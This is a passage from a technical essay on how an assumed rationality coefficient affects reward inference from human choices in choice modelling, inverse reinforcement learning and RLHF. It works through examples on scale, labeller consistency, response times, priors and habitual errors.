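The theorem is harder to use than the toll example suggests, because it takes the scores inside the choice formula as given, whereas real data contain only choices. Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair of replies. A single comparison of that pair cannot identify the scale, and repeated comparisons can do so only if their margins conflict, as the two tolls do. The researchers take their margins from labellers' ratings of preference strength, which they space equally by default. These ratings may not have fixed units. A labeller who reports a strong preference may mean that the gap between the replies is large, or that it is large compared with her uncertainty about the prompt. Khorasani and colleagues derive a training objective for each reading and say that the noisy-choice model does not determine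 which to use.

### Noise that differs between situations

Even one person's rewards can end up in different units, as happened with the roads and restaurants. Suppose the commuter prefers one road by 1 in the morning and another by 1 in the evening. In the morning she is alert, with β = 4, and takes her preferred road 98% of the time. In the evening she is tired, with β = 0.5, and takes it 62% of the time. An analyst who uses one β̂ for both infers gaps of 4/β̂ and 0.5/β̂, so the first is eight times the second, whatever the value of β̂ (own calculation).

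The analyst still ranks the roads correctly within the morning and within the evening, but goes wrong when weighing one against the other. If the city can keep only one of her preferred roads open, the analyst will choose the morning one, even if she cares up to eight times as much about the evening.

In a language model, the prompts correspond to morning and evening. If developers could optimise each prompt separately and without a penalty, only the ranking of its replies would matter. But one set of weights produces all the replies, so improving some makes others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore made trade-offs between prompts, and the relative scale of their rewards affects those trade-offs.

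Khorasani and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating a noise scale for each prompt. To pool information across prompts, they use a small network that predicts the scale, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, their best version won 68% and 65% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on two sets of prompts, as judged by another reward model. This version also uses the strength ratings and corrects for reply length, so the win rates don't isolate the benefit of the noise scale. They add that the fitted scale may reflect errors in their auxiliary models as well as labellers' noise.

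Choice modellers have known about the problem for decades. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that the unit of an estimated utility depends on the variance of the errors. Two data sets with identical preferences but different amounts of noise therefore give coefficients of different sizes. The paper also proposed a test that separates differences in scale from differences in preferences.

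Such a test relies on the fact that a change of scale multiplies every coefficient by the same number. Suppose one survey of travellers gives weights of 1 for time, 2 for the fare and 0.5 for scenery, and another gives 2, 4 and 1. Every weight doubles, so a difference in noise alone can explain the change. If the weight for scenery had stayed at 0.5, noise alone could not explain the results, and the groups must want different things.

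However, proportional weights could also mean that the second group cares twice as much about everything. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) describes the first interpretation, in which some consumers choose more randomly than others, and combines it with a model of differing tastes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies the same interpretation to RLHF. It gives all labellers one reward function and lets the scale depend on facts about the labeller, such as age or expertise. Because the reward function is shared, differences in the labellers' consistency reveal their relative scales. They don't determine the overall scale, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that part of the scale function is known. Under this model, a labeller who cares less than others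 about every difference between replies counts as less rational.

### Does consistency measure strength?

Since choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap, an analyst who treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preference has to assume that β is the same across the choices being compared. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is reasonable.

One argument for the assumption is that a person's mistakes carry information about her utilities. If she never made any, her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences. Gölz and colleagues point out that if she follows the Bradley–Terry model and makes each comparison many times, an analyst could recover her utilities up to a constant and pick the best option. The assumption has also worked in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry model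 without any β and calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

Whitfill and Slocum argue against it with two comparisons. In the first, the replies are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the second, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Labellers would choose the better reply nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

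The model can represent one reward gap as twice another even when both choice probabilities are nearly 100%, because the log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. But an analyst would need a few hundred repetitions of the same comparison to tell these probabilities apart, and preference data sets typically contain each comparison once.

A deeper reason to doubt the answer is that deriving the Boltzmann rule from errors of perception requires independent errors with the same spread for every option. When two replies differ by only one word, a labeller who misjudges one misjudges the other in the same way, so the errors cancel and even a trivial difference decides the choice almost every time. Consistency in these cases depends on how easy the difference is to see. A dangerous medical error may be hard for a layperson to notice, so choices about it could be less consistent than choices about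 spelling.

The rationality coefficient also depends on effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses the multiplier in the Bradley–Terry formula to measure a labeller's commitment, with 1 for the ideal labeller and 0 for one who answers at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring labellers by their consistency, for instance over time and across different wordings, and giving unreliable ones less weight in training. On this interpretation, a consistent labeller counts for more because her answers are trustworthy, not because her preferences are strong.

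Choices alone cannot show which interpretation is right. In the simulated labelling for *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if a pair is judged correctly 90% of the time, either doubling the temperature or halving the difference in return lowers that rate to 75%.

Whitfill and Slocum gathered evidence from outside the choices by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with a better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, and the labellers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This suggests that the choices missed much of the information about how strongly labellers preferred one reply to another, but some of the difference may come from a mismatch of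 scale, because squared error also depends on the units.

Their other statistical argument is weaker. They report that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, and count this against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model only requires the errors on a given pair to be logistic, and the gaps can have any distribution across pairs.

Money gives each labeller a unit, provided that an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. It doesn't give different labellers a common unit, since a rich person may offer more for a small improvement than a poor person offers for a large one. Whitfill and Slocum recommend dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which by convention treats everyone's preferences as equally strong on average. The amounts were also hypothetical.

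The objection to treating consistent choices as evidence of strong preferences is convincing when we compare different people or different kinds of question. It is weaker for one person making similar choices under similar conditions, where a constant β is at least plausible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is similarly cautious, concluding that RLHF can produce useful policies but that optimising for preferences does not measure welfare unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation.

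### Response times as separate evidence

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so decision times might provide the second measurement that choices lack. The usual model is drift diffusion, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about the two options until the total reaches a boundary at +a or −a. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap d. A larger a represents more caution, because the person waits for more evidence before deciding.

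*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 2ad, so this person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a. The average decision time is (a/d) tanh(ad). If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then

(average choice) / (average decision time) = d/a.

Choices alone give the product of caution and strength, and this ratio gives strength divided by caution, so together they determine both caution and strength. Suppose two people each choose their preferred option 88% of the time. The first has caution a = 1 and strength d = 1, and the second has a = 2 and d = 0.5. Their choices look the same, but their decisions take an average of 0.76 and 3.05 units of time, respectively, so the analyst can tell that the second person is more cautious and has the weaker preference (own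 calculation).

The 2024 paper doesn't take this last step because its task is to find the best option, and d/a ranks options as well as d does. It uses response times to learn faster. When a preference is strong, the person nearly always chooses the same option, so another choice adds almost no information, but the response time is still informative. In simulations based on three real data sets, adding response times reduced the number of wrong final answers.

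More recent work applies the idea to reward models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model cannot in general adapt to a new person's rewards from their choices alone, but can if it is also given response times. However, its drift diffusion model puts the boundaries at ±½ for everyone, which makes β equal to 1 and assumes away the differences in caution that would distort the scale. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training objective in which small errors in estimating the timing model do not bias the learned reward. This presumably gives less protection if drift diffusion is the wrong model of how long people take.

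Even if the model is right, using response times replaces one assumption about units with another. The formulas above assume that the accumulating evidence has the same amount of random noise for everyone. If one person's drift, boundary and noise were all twice as large as another's, the two would make the same choices in the same times (own calculation). Within the model, response times therefore separate caution from strength, but they measure strength relative to the noise, so comparing two people still requires assuming that their noise is equal.

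Response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the question takes to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing times only within groups, such as the answers of a single labeller. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones, so it needs no formula connecting time to strength of preference. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of the standard Bradley–Terry approach with 61–83% of the data.

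But when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on real data from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts, they found that response times did not help. They suspect the procedure was at fault, because the workers also had to rate and justify their preferences, which lengthened the recorded times. Using the workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

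Agreement between the four people who judged each pair worked best. It raised the score by 3.0 points, and the method matched the standard approach's final result with about 30% fewer comparisons. Agreement is a form of consistency, measured across people instead of over time, so this result somewhat supports the view that consistency carries information about strength. The support is limited because RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a reward model picks the better reply. A model could do well on it while being badly wrong about how much more a medical error matters than a spelling mistake.

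## Overestimating and underestimating rationality with limited data

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions held before seeing any behaviour. This prior usually has its own scale, so a wrong β̂ no longer just rescales the estimated rewards. When data are scarce, the error can change which option the person seems to prefer.

### A Gaussian prior

Suppose the prior for a reward gap r is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Choices depend on r only through the exponent u = β̂r, so the analyst can do all the inference on u and divide by β̂ at the end. The prior for u is normal with standard deviation β̂σ. An analyst who knew the true β would have the same prior for u after replacing σ with

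σ′ = (β̂/β) σ.

These two analysts see the same choices and reach the same posterior for u. Using a wrong β̂ is therefore equivalent to using the right β with the prior variance multiplied by (β̂/β)², then making the usual change of units. Overestimating the commuter's rationality fivefold has the same effect as expecting her preferences to be five times as strong as the prior was meant to allow. If the prior mean isn't zero, the mean of u is also multiplied by β̂/β. Like the result for pure rescaling, this one also holds for sequences of decisions under softmax over Q*, and under the soft-optimal policy with the consistent entropy weight.

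The table shows the most probable value of u when σ = 1 and the commuter takes the river road on 80% of her trips. Without a prior, every entry would be 1.39 (own calculation).

| β̂ | u after 10 trips | u after 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

A low β̂ pulls the estimate strongly towards indifference, and more trips weaken the pull. After n choices, the prior's share of the total information about u is roughly

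1 / (1 + n p(1 − p) β̂²σ²),

where p is the probability of the more popular option. With β̂ = 1 this share is 38% after ten trips and 0.6% after a thousand. Because n appears multiplied by β̂², an analyst who halves β̂ needs four times as many choices to reduce the prior to the same share (own calculation).

For a single pair of roads, this pull cannot reverse a preference, since it only moves the estimate towards zero. But it can change how several options rank when the analyst has more data about some than others. Suppose the commuter chose a canal road over the motorway on three days out of three, and the river road over the motorway on 30 days out of 40. With σ = 1 for both gaps and β̂ = 1, the estimated advantage over the motorway is 0.88 for the canal road and 0.97 for the river road. With β̂ = 5, the estimates are 0.63 and 0.22, so the canal road comes first (own calculation). An analyst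 who assumes β = 5 treats the three consistent choices as strong evidence, because a person with that β would seldom make them by luck.

A hard limit on the size of the reward has a different effect from a Gaussian prior. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weight vector has a known maximum length. If β̂ is too high, the rescaled reward is shorter than the true one and always stays within the limit. If β̂ is too low, the rescaled reward is longer and may exceed the limit, and then even unlimited data won't correct the error. Underestimation is therefore the more dangerous mistake under a hard limit. The paper's main results assume a known temperature, but it reports that the guarantees still hold when the temperature is wrong, with an additional error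 proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

### Rewards of fixed length

Ghosal and colleagues went further and fixed the size of the reward. Their simulated person moves around a 10×10 grid in which every tile has one of four colours, except for a goal in the bottom-right corner that ends the episode. A reward function gives each colour a number, and the squares of the four numbers must add up to 1, so the reward is a vector of length 1 and only its direction can vary.

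If the true β is 1 and the analyst assumes β̂ = 2, the reward that would fit perfectly has length ½, but the candidates all have length 1. The analyst may then compensate by changing the reward's direction. Suppose there are two colours, with a true reward of 1 for blue and 0 for red, and a person only chooses between one blue tile and one red tile. Her log-odds for blue are 1, so the analyst with β̂ = 2 needs a gap of 0.5 between the two rewards. The pair (0.91, 0.41) has length 1 and the right gap, but it makes red look nearly half as good as blue. With β̂ = 0.5 the analyst needs a gap of 2, which is too large for any pair of length 1. The closest pair is (0.71, −0.71), which makes red look like something to avoid (own calculation).

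More varied questions remove this error. A candidate's average log-likelihood has two parts. The first is largest when the candidate points in the same direction as the average difference between the chosen and rejected options. The second comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, and it is equal for all candidates of length 1 if the questions are spread evenly over all directions. Only the first part then affects which candidate scores highest, and if the person is Boltzmann-rational, the true reward does so at any positive β̂ (own calculation). Colours on a grid won't be spread so evenly, but the result suggests that much of the harm in these experiments comes from having little data.

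### Three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues argue that when β is uncertain, it is safer to underestimate it than to overestimate it. They support this with three propositions, all of which need some correction.

The first states that if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every finite β̂, meaning that no other reward makes the observed choice more probable. This is false for a single choice. Suppose the true reward is 0.77 for blue and 0.64 for red, so that an optimal person picks the blue tile. With β̂ = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 53%, while a reward of 0.71 for blue and −0.71 for red gives it 80% (own calculation). The proof starts from the fact that the true reward ranks the chosen option highest, but wrongly infers that no other reward fits that choice better. It also drops the denominator of the Boltzmann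 rule, which differs between candidate rewards. By the argument above, the conclusion does hold for unlimited, evenly spread comparisons, which is probably enough for how Ghosal and colleagues use it.

According to the second proposition, the robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases, meaning that its posterior over rewards has lower entropy. The proof covers only β̂ = 0, where the posterior equals the prior, and the limit as β̂ approaches infinity, where only rewards that make the person's choice optimal keep any probability. For a single comparison, the proposition also holds between these extremes if all candidate rewards start equally likely and each one's opposite is also a candidate, as on a full sphere. Each reward and its opposite then share a fixed amount of probability, and a higher β̂ divides it less equally.

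With several comparisons, assuming a higher rationality coefficient β̂ can make the analyst less confident that a preference is strong. Suppose four candidate rewards are equally likely, and they make the first option better by 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −1. The person picks the first option all five times. At β̂ = 2, the analyst gives the first candidate a probability of 89%. As β̂ approaches infinity, this falls to 50%, because even a tiny preference would then explain five identical choices (own calculation).

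The third proposition bounds the probability of a mistake under the true reward. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by d, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−β̂d), a bound that shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows. The bound is correct, but the probability itself can rise before it falls. For example, with ten options whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and eight zeros, the probability of picking the second-best is 10% at β̂ = 0 and 37% at β̂ = 5 (own calculation).

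A bigger gap in the argument is that the posterior depends on how the true reward compares with its rivals, and the proposition bounds only the true reward. Suppose that, for the commuter's ten trips, either the river road or the motorway is better by 1, and that the eight river trips were the correct choices. Raising β̂ from 1 to 5 makes the record about 140 times less probable under the true reward, but reduces its probability far more under the rival. The odds for the true reward therefore rise from about 400 to 1 to about 10 trillion to 1 (own calculation).

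Overestimating rationality is harmful when a rival reward easily explains the person's mistakes. Suppose a person with β = 1 makes five comparisons. Under the true reward, one option is better by 1 in each comparison, and she picks the better option four times out of five, about as often as the model predicts. A rival reward depends mostly on a colour that hardly appears in these five questions, and under it each option she picked is better by 0.1. The two rewards have equal prior probability (own calculation).

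| β̂ | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 7% |

The analyst who assumes 0.2 reaches the right conclusion with less confidence than the evidence supports. The one who assumes 5 is confident of the wrong conclusion, because a single mistake counts for more than the four correct choices together.

This happens because each choice moves the estimate in proportion to the probability the model gave the other option. When β̂ is high and the options' rewards clearly differ, a correct choice has almost no influence, while a mistake has nearly its full influence. When β̂ is very low, the model gives every option close to even odds, so all choices have about the same weight and correct ones can outweigh mistakes. The rival in this example has to agree with all five choices by chance. Such a match is common with a thousand candidates and five choices, but it becomes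 rarer as choices accumulate.

### Simulations with Boltzmann-rational people

Ghosal and colleagues tested their advice in the coloured grid, where each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. They used 1,000 candidate rewards spread over the sphere, which made exact Bayesian inference possible. The simulated person answered five randomly chosen queries of one type: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, or emergency stops. In an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's plan in advance and picks when to halt it. The analyst averaged the candidate rewards, weighted by posterior probability, and found the optimal policy for this average.

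They measured the result by normalised regret, which is 0 if the policy earns as much true reward as the best possible policy and 1 if it earns only as much as random behaviour. They compared three ways of setting β̂: a default of 1, a value fitted to separate calibration data, and the true β.

When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. When people were more rational than the default assumed, the default did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues set out to explain this asymmetry.

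However, this comparison confounds the direction of the error with how noisy the person is. The default was always 1, so the analyst overestimated only people with β below 1 and underestimated only people with β above 1. Five answers from a careful person contain so much information that the analyst can find a good policy with almost any positive β̂, but a careless person's answers contain little, so how the analyst weighs them matters more. The simulations therefore show that a default of 1 is risky for noisy people, but they don't isolate the effect of the error's direction. A cleaner test would hold the person fixed and vary β̂. Ghosal and colleagues did this only for shortsighted simulated people, and a lower assumed value also did better there.

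Ghosal and colleagues report an exception in their appendix, where underestimating rationality increased the squared difference between the inferred and true reward vectors even though regret stayed low. They attribute this to rewards that differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour. That can be only part of the explanation, because on a grid with a goal, adding a constant to every tile's reward changes how attractive a longer route is.

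A simpler explanation is that the averaged reward shrinks. At a low β̂, the posterior stays spread over the whole sphere, and opposite candidate rewards nearly cancel in the average. For comparisons, this leaves a short vector that points in the direction of the average difference between chosen and rejected options. The optimal policy depends only on the direction, so underestimating rationality can still give low regret, but the vector's short length understates how strong the preferences are. The squared error approaches 1, the squared length of the true reward, whereas a full-length estimate that is 30 degrees off has an error of only 0.27 (own calculation).

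If the prior matches the population of rewards and the inference is exact, the policy that is optimal for the posterior average reward at the true β earns the highest expected reward of any policy based on the same data. Deliberately underestimating β therefore can't raise the expected reward above this level, despite the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. The advice to guess low applies to someone who doesn't know β.

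### Choosing which questions to ask

The coefficient also affects which questions the robot chooses to ask. Ghosal and colleagues let the robot pick the query it expected to reduce its uncertainty most, a calculation that depends on β̂. When all types of feedback had the same β, comparisons were more informative at low values and demonstrations only at high ones, even though a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories and a comparison is a choice between two.

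They explain the result with a small artificial example in which most choices would reveal little about the reward. A very noisy person who is free to pick any option will usually make one of these uninformative choices. A comparison can leave them out and offer only two options that distinguish between the candidate rewards.

In the simulation mentioned earlier, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The team gave the robot either these values or the default of 1, separately for choosing queries and for interpreting the answers. Using the true values was particularly important for choosing queries, because the default makes comparisons look much less reliable than they are. In a second experiment, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations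 anyway, which was reasonable, and the larger losses came from treating the answers as more reliable than they were.

The first experiment shows a limit to the advice to guess a low rationality coefficient. Underestimating the reliability of one type of feedback does little harm when interpreting answers already collected, but it can stop the robot from asking its best questions.

### Measuring β with a known reward

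Measuring β is better than guessing low. Ghosal and colleagues measured it in a calibration phase, where the person pursues a reward function chosen by the analyst. Since the rewards are known, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann rule and can be estimated, as it can with a varying toll. The best-fitting β makes the model's average reward per choice equal to the average the person earned. For example, if the person makes 20 comparisons between options whose rewards differ by 1 and chooses the better option in 16, the estimate is log 4, or 1.39 (own calculation).

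Their simulations used four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each. They report mean errors in the fitted coefficient of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops, and call the procedure highly accurate. The error for comparisons is surprisingly low. If β is 1, the standard error from 20 comparisons is at least about 0.34, even when every pair has the most informative gap in reward (own calculation). This bound is proportional to β, so the reported average presumably comes mainly from very noisy simulated people, with low β, or from more data than the main experiments used.

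Calibration by maximum likelihood can overestimate β when people are careful. Someone with β = 5 has an 87% chance of getting all 20 comparisons right when the gap is 1 (own calculation). If they do, the likelihood keeps rising with β̂, so no finite value fits best and the estimate will be the highest value the software allows. Ghosal and colleagues warn about errors in this direction, though a prior on β would limit the damage.

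The researchers also tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person received five reward functions, shown as points per colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β̂ on four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth, giving 35 trials.

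The fitted coefficient performed better than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants' choices were close to optimal. The 35 trials come from seven people, so if the tests treated the trials as independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. The result for demonstrations also depends on an interface built to produce errors.

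The more basic limit is that participants pursued an assigned reward in both the calibration and the test, so nobody checked whether a β measured with points in a game applies to a person's own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires them to "incept" a reward into someone's head, and that this may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators.

Calibration also raises a problem of units, because it measures β per point. The experiments could use this β directly because the inferred rewards had the same fixed length as the calibration rewards. A commuter's feelings about her journey need not have that length. If they matter twice as much to her as a reward vector of length 1 on the points scale, the calibrated β̂ is right, but the true reward is missing from the candidates. The analyst would have to let the length vary, and with enough data could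 then skip the calibration, because a wrong β̂ would only rescale the inferred reward.

Other methods estimate the coefficient and the reward from the same behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the unknown reward while fitting β̂. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) fits each demonstrator a separate precision β and a term for how far that person's reward deviates from the common one. This needs no calibration task, but, as with labellers who share a reward function, it shows only how noisy people are relative to one another.

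### Crossing true and assumed coefficients

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent paper published in August 2026, varies β and β̂ independently. It introduces QVIRL, a method that approximates the posterior over optimal action values by a Gaussian distribution and derives the rewards from it. The paper simulates four experts with different values of β, ranging from one who acts at random to one who acts optimally. It then trains QVIRL on each expert with each of the four values as β̂, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds.

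The researchers measured how much probability the learner gave to the optimal action in each state, compared with the expert. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it deliberately underestimated the expert's rationality. With more demonstrations, according to the researchers, β̂ had a more pronounced effect as a regulariser (something that limits fitting to noise) and explained more of the variation in the results. They found it better to underestimate rationality slightly than to overestimate it. The experiment therefore supports the asymmetry without tying each kind of error to a different kind of person. However, it supports only slight underestimation, which is a narrower recommendation than the one for a single demonstration.

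The growing effect may be consistent with the Gaussian calculation, in which the prior fades as data accumulate, because 15 demonstrations are still very few. The paper's main gridworld experiments use a grid of 64 squares and demonstrations of at most five steps. If the same holds here, 15 demonstrations contain at most 75 actions, or about one per square, and the prior still dominates in much of the grid.

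The benefit of a deliberate underestimate needs a different explanation, since exact inference with a correct prior should do best on average at the true β. The prior was roughly correct in the main gridworld experiments, where the researchers drew the rewards from the same Gaussian distribution that the method assumed. One possible explanation is that QVIRL replaces the maximum of several uncertain values with a Gaussian and also approximates the choice probabilities, and a lower β̂ may offset the resulting errors. Another is that the experiment measures the probability of the optimal action rather than the reward a policy earns, so a learner can rank the actions perfectly and still score badly by giving the best one too little probability. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with exact sampling from the posterior, which the paper already uses as a benchmark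 on small grids, and scoring it by regret.

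## Errors that repeat, and why independent noise cannot represent them

Suppose the commuter misjudged the motorway in her first week and has avoided it ever since. Under the Boltzmann rule she makes a new, independent error every morning, so an analyst counts twenty trips along the river as twenty separate judgements, when she made only one. Changing β̂ doesn't fix this, because β controls the size of the errors but not the correlation between them.

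### Three departures from independent noise

The derivation of the Boltzmann rule from errors of perception makes it easier to see which assumption fails. Suppose that on day t, person i acts as if option c were worth

r(c) + b(c) + hᵢ(c) + εᵢₜ(c)

and takes the option with the highest total. Here r is the true reward, which for now is the same for everyone, and ε is a Gumbel error with a spread of 1/β that each person draws afresh every day. The Boltzmann rule holds if b and h are zero and β is constant. There are three ways for this to fail:

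- A persistent error is a nonzero h. Each person draws it once and then acts on it repeatedly, and across people it averages to zero. Habits and fixed misjudgements are of this kind.
- A bias in one direction is a nonzero b. Most people share it, and it depends on the options in a predictable way. Short-sighted people undervalue rewards that come late, and optimists overvalue options that might turn out well.
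- Noise of varying size means that β depends on the situation, as when the commuter is alert in the morning and tired in the evening. Her errors are still independent and favour neither road.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the term "systematic suboptimality" for deviations from optimal behaviour that are consistent over time rather than independent. Persistent errors and biases in one direction are both examples.

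More data reduces only some of these errors. Observing more trips by the same person averages out ε but not h or b. Observing more people also averages out h, although this changes the scale of the estimate. The shared error b remains in both cases. Suppose the motorway is truly better by 0.5, but everybody overrates the river road by 1. With β = 1, the log-odds for the river road are 0.5, and the analyst concludes that the river road is better by 0.5/β̂, which has the wrong sign for every positive β̂ (own calculation).

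An analyst who has only one person's choices between one pair of roads can't tell b from h, because each adds a constant to the gap. Separating them requires data on other people or other decisions. For example, short-sightedness should also affect how the commuter saves money, while a habit of driving along the river need not.

When the size of the noise varies between situations, preferences from those situations are in different units, as the morning and evening trips showed. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) warns of the same problem in comparisons between groups of people.

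### Past actions under the Boltzmann rule

Under either of the standard models for sequences of decisions, the probability of an action depends only on the current state and the reward function. The probability of a whole record of actions, given the states, is therefore a product with one factor per decision:

P(a₁, …, a_T | s₁, …, s_T, r) = π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T).

The probability of the next action given everything that came before is the probability of the record with that action divided by the probability of the record without it. All the earlier factors cancel, leaving only π(a_t | s_t). Laidlaw and Dragan derive the same result for a person who chooses among whole trajectories. The return is a sum over time steps, so its exponential is a product, and the factors from past steps cancel.

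Their example is a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same probability as for the first.

If the river road is better for the commuter by 1 and β = 1, the model gives the commuter a 73% chance of taking it each day. Twenty motorway trips in a row then have a probability of about 4 in a trillion, but the model still gives the river road a 73% chance on day twenty-one (own calculation).

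When the reward is unknown, past choices affect the prediction, but only by changing the analyst's estimate of the reward. If the commuter's surroundings don't explain a regularity in her behaviour, the analyst therefore attributes it to her reward function. For example, an analyst who sees her take the motorway twenty times concludes that she likes the motorway.

### Evidence that people repeat themselves

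Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people who return to a situation usually repeat what they did before, and that they behave similarly in similar situations. They suggest several causes, including consistent biases, muscle memory and limited computational resources. As evidence, they cite two personality psychology studies of behavioural consistency, published in 1991 and 2010.

Psychologists have long argued about how consistent people's behaviour is across situations, and the evidence is more mixed than this suggests. According to the textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the research goes back more than 80 years and includes thousands of studies. Expressive behaviour, such as how loudly a person talks or how much they gesture, is likely to be consistent. Goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone, is more likely to depend on the situation, and this is the kind of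 behaviour that reward inference is mostly concerned with.

However, much of that debate is about whether a person behaves similarly in different situations. The objection to the Boltzmann rule requires only that a person behave similarly when the same situation recurs. Someone who is talkative with friends and silent at work every week is inconsistent across situations but highly consistent within each one. Her behaviour amounts to a stable policy, with a regular response to each state.

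The psychological evidence also doesn't show that the repeated behaviour is a mistake. Somebody who takes the river road every day because she loves the view is just as consistent as somebody who takes it from habit.

### One person with a habit

Suppose the commuter takes road A on all n of her trips, and let d be the reward gap in favour of A. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of this record is

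[1 / (1 + exp(−β̂d))]ⁿ.

The likelihood keeps rising as the gap d increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of d is infinite. This happens even after one trip, but each additional trip makes a moderate gap fit the record less well.

A prior keeps the estimate finite. With a standard normal prior on d, the most probable gap satisfies

d = n β̂ / (1 + exp(β̂d)).

The table gives the solution for three values of β̂ (own calculation).

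| Assumed β̂ | After 1 trip | After 4 trips | After 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Suppose instead that the commuter chose once, following the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and has repeated that choice without thinking ever since. Her later trips carry no information about her preferences, so the right estimate is 0.40 after any number of trips. The analyst with β̂ = 1 reaches 2.13 after twenty trips. A car acting on this estimate would pay a toll of 2 to keep her on a road that she picked on her first day and may not prefer.

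The analyst could choose a β̂ that gives 0.40 after twenty trips, but the estimate would rise again with the twenty-first, because each repetition counts as new evidence at any finite β̂. Repetitions add nothing only at β̂ = ∞, where the first trip already rules out every reward function that favours the other road. But the analyst must then assume that the first choice was correct, and a single trip along the other road would contradict the model. For a pure habit, the right correction is to weight each of the n identical trips by 1/n. This changes how much evidence the record contains, whereas β̂ changes how much each choice reveals and also sets the units of the inferred reward.

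Real habits are rarely this complete. If the commuter reconsiders her route every Monday and repeats it for the rest of the week, twenty working days contain four decisions, and the estimate should be 1.04. The analyst would need to know how often she reconsiders, but can't read that directly from the record if she chooses the same route every time.

### One error per person

A habit is easy to overlook in data from many people, because the group as a whole can follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Suppose every commuter truly prefers road A by d. Before her first trip, each of them draws one Gumbel error for each road, with a spread of 1/β, and from then on she takes whichever road looked better. The share of commuters who take road A is

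exp(βd) / (1 + exp(βd)),

which is the Boltzmann probability. If an analyst picks one trip at random from each commuter, the data are indistinguishable from the choices of people who draw new errors every day. With d = 1 and β = 1, 73% of commuters take road A. But the other 27% take the worse road every day, while under the usual model every commuter takes it on about 27% of her days.

Suppose the analyst records 100 of these commuters for twenty days each. There are 2,000 trips but only 100 independent errors. Treating the trips as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 for the log-odds, when the correct figure is 0.23 (own calculation). The estimated gap isn't biased towards either road, and it becomes accurate as the number of commuters grows, but recording the same commuters for another year wouldn't improve it.

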